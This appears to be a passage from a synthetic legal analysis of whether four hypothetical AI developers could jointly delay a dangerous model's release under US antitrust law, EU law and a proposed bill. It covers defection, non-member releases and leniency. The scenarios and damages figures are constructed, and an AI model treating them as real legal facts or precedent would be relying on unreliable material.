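Without a sponsor, the consortium could keep testing and certification and leave each release decision to the company concerned. After the June test, the testers would send the technical result to all four members. Cedar might postpone its model, and Alder and Birch might then postpone theirs for their own reasons. They should not discuss their dates, because a plaintiff would cite similar decisions soon after a joint meeting as evidence of an agreement. This arrangement might still produce a delay, but it would not guarantee one.

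If Congress passed the Schiff-Banks bill, the members could use it instead of section 708 for the delay. They should still file the NCRPA notice. The bill would also cover joint testing, but if a court decided that the testers had a substantial commercial purpose, the notice could reduce the damages for the testing from $600 million to $243 million. The notice would not reduce damages for the delay.

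The combination is legally workable, but only the testing part is both quick to set up and within the developers' control. They could also create a standards organization themselves but would have to share control of it.

### Gaps under every model

Foreign competition law would apply whichever American law the members used. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for an anticompetitive agreement that affects the European market. A 2023 European regulation exempts some joint research from competition law, but an agreement to limit sales generally loses the exemption. Releasing Cedar's model only in Europe would not avoid the problem, because an attacker there could still use it against an American water plant.

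The gap would grow if the delay involved more countries. Felstead reports Anthropic's view that an effective pause needs well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Each new country could add a competition authority that an American statute does not bind. The consortium would need approval abroad, or governments would have to order the delay themselves.

Even if every authority approves the agreement, it can restrain only the developers who join, and the least careful ones have the least reason to do so. Suppose a fifth company releases a comparable model on June 24. Attackers then have the capability that the consortium wanted to keep from them, while the four members keep losing sales. The members could end the delay early, but they could not safely agree to cut off the fifth company's computing power. The NCRPA and the SDOAA would not protect that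 boycott. The Schiff-Banks bill might, because of the gap in its ban on boycotts.

A member might also break the agreement. If Birch released its model on July 3, the others would have no safe way to stop it under the NCRPA or the SDOAA, since courts generally won't enforce an illegal promise. Under section 708, Birch could leave by giving written notice. The Schiff-Banks bill would probably make the contract enforceable, but a judge might need weeks to hear the case. If Birch had let the public download its model by then, a court order would come too late.

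Birch might also have a reason to confess. If the Justice Department treated an unprotected delay as a crime, the first member to report it could seek leniency from prosecution. If that member received leniency and also helped the private plaintiffs, another part of the 2004 law that contained the SDOAA would limit its liability to the actual damages from its own sales. If Birch had a quarter of the sales, it would pay $50 million, and Alder, Cedar and Dogwood would be liable for the other $550 million.
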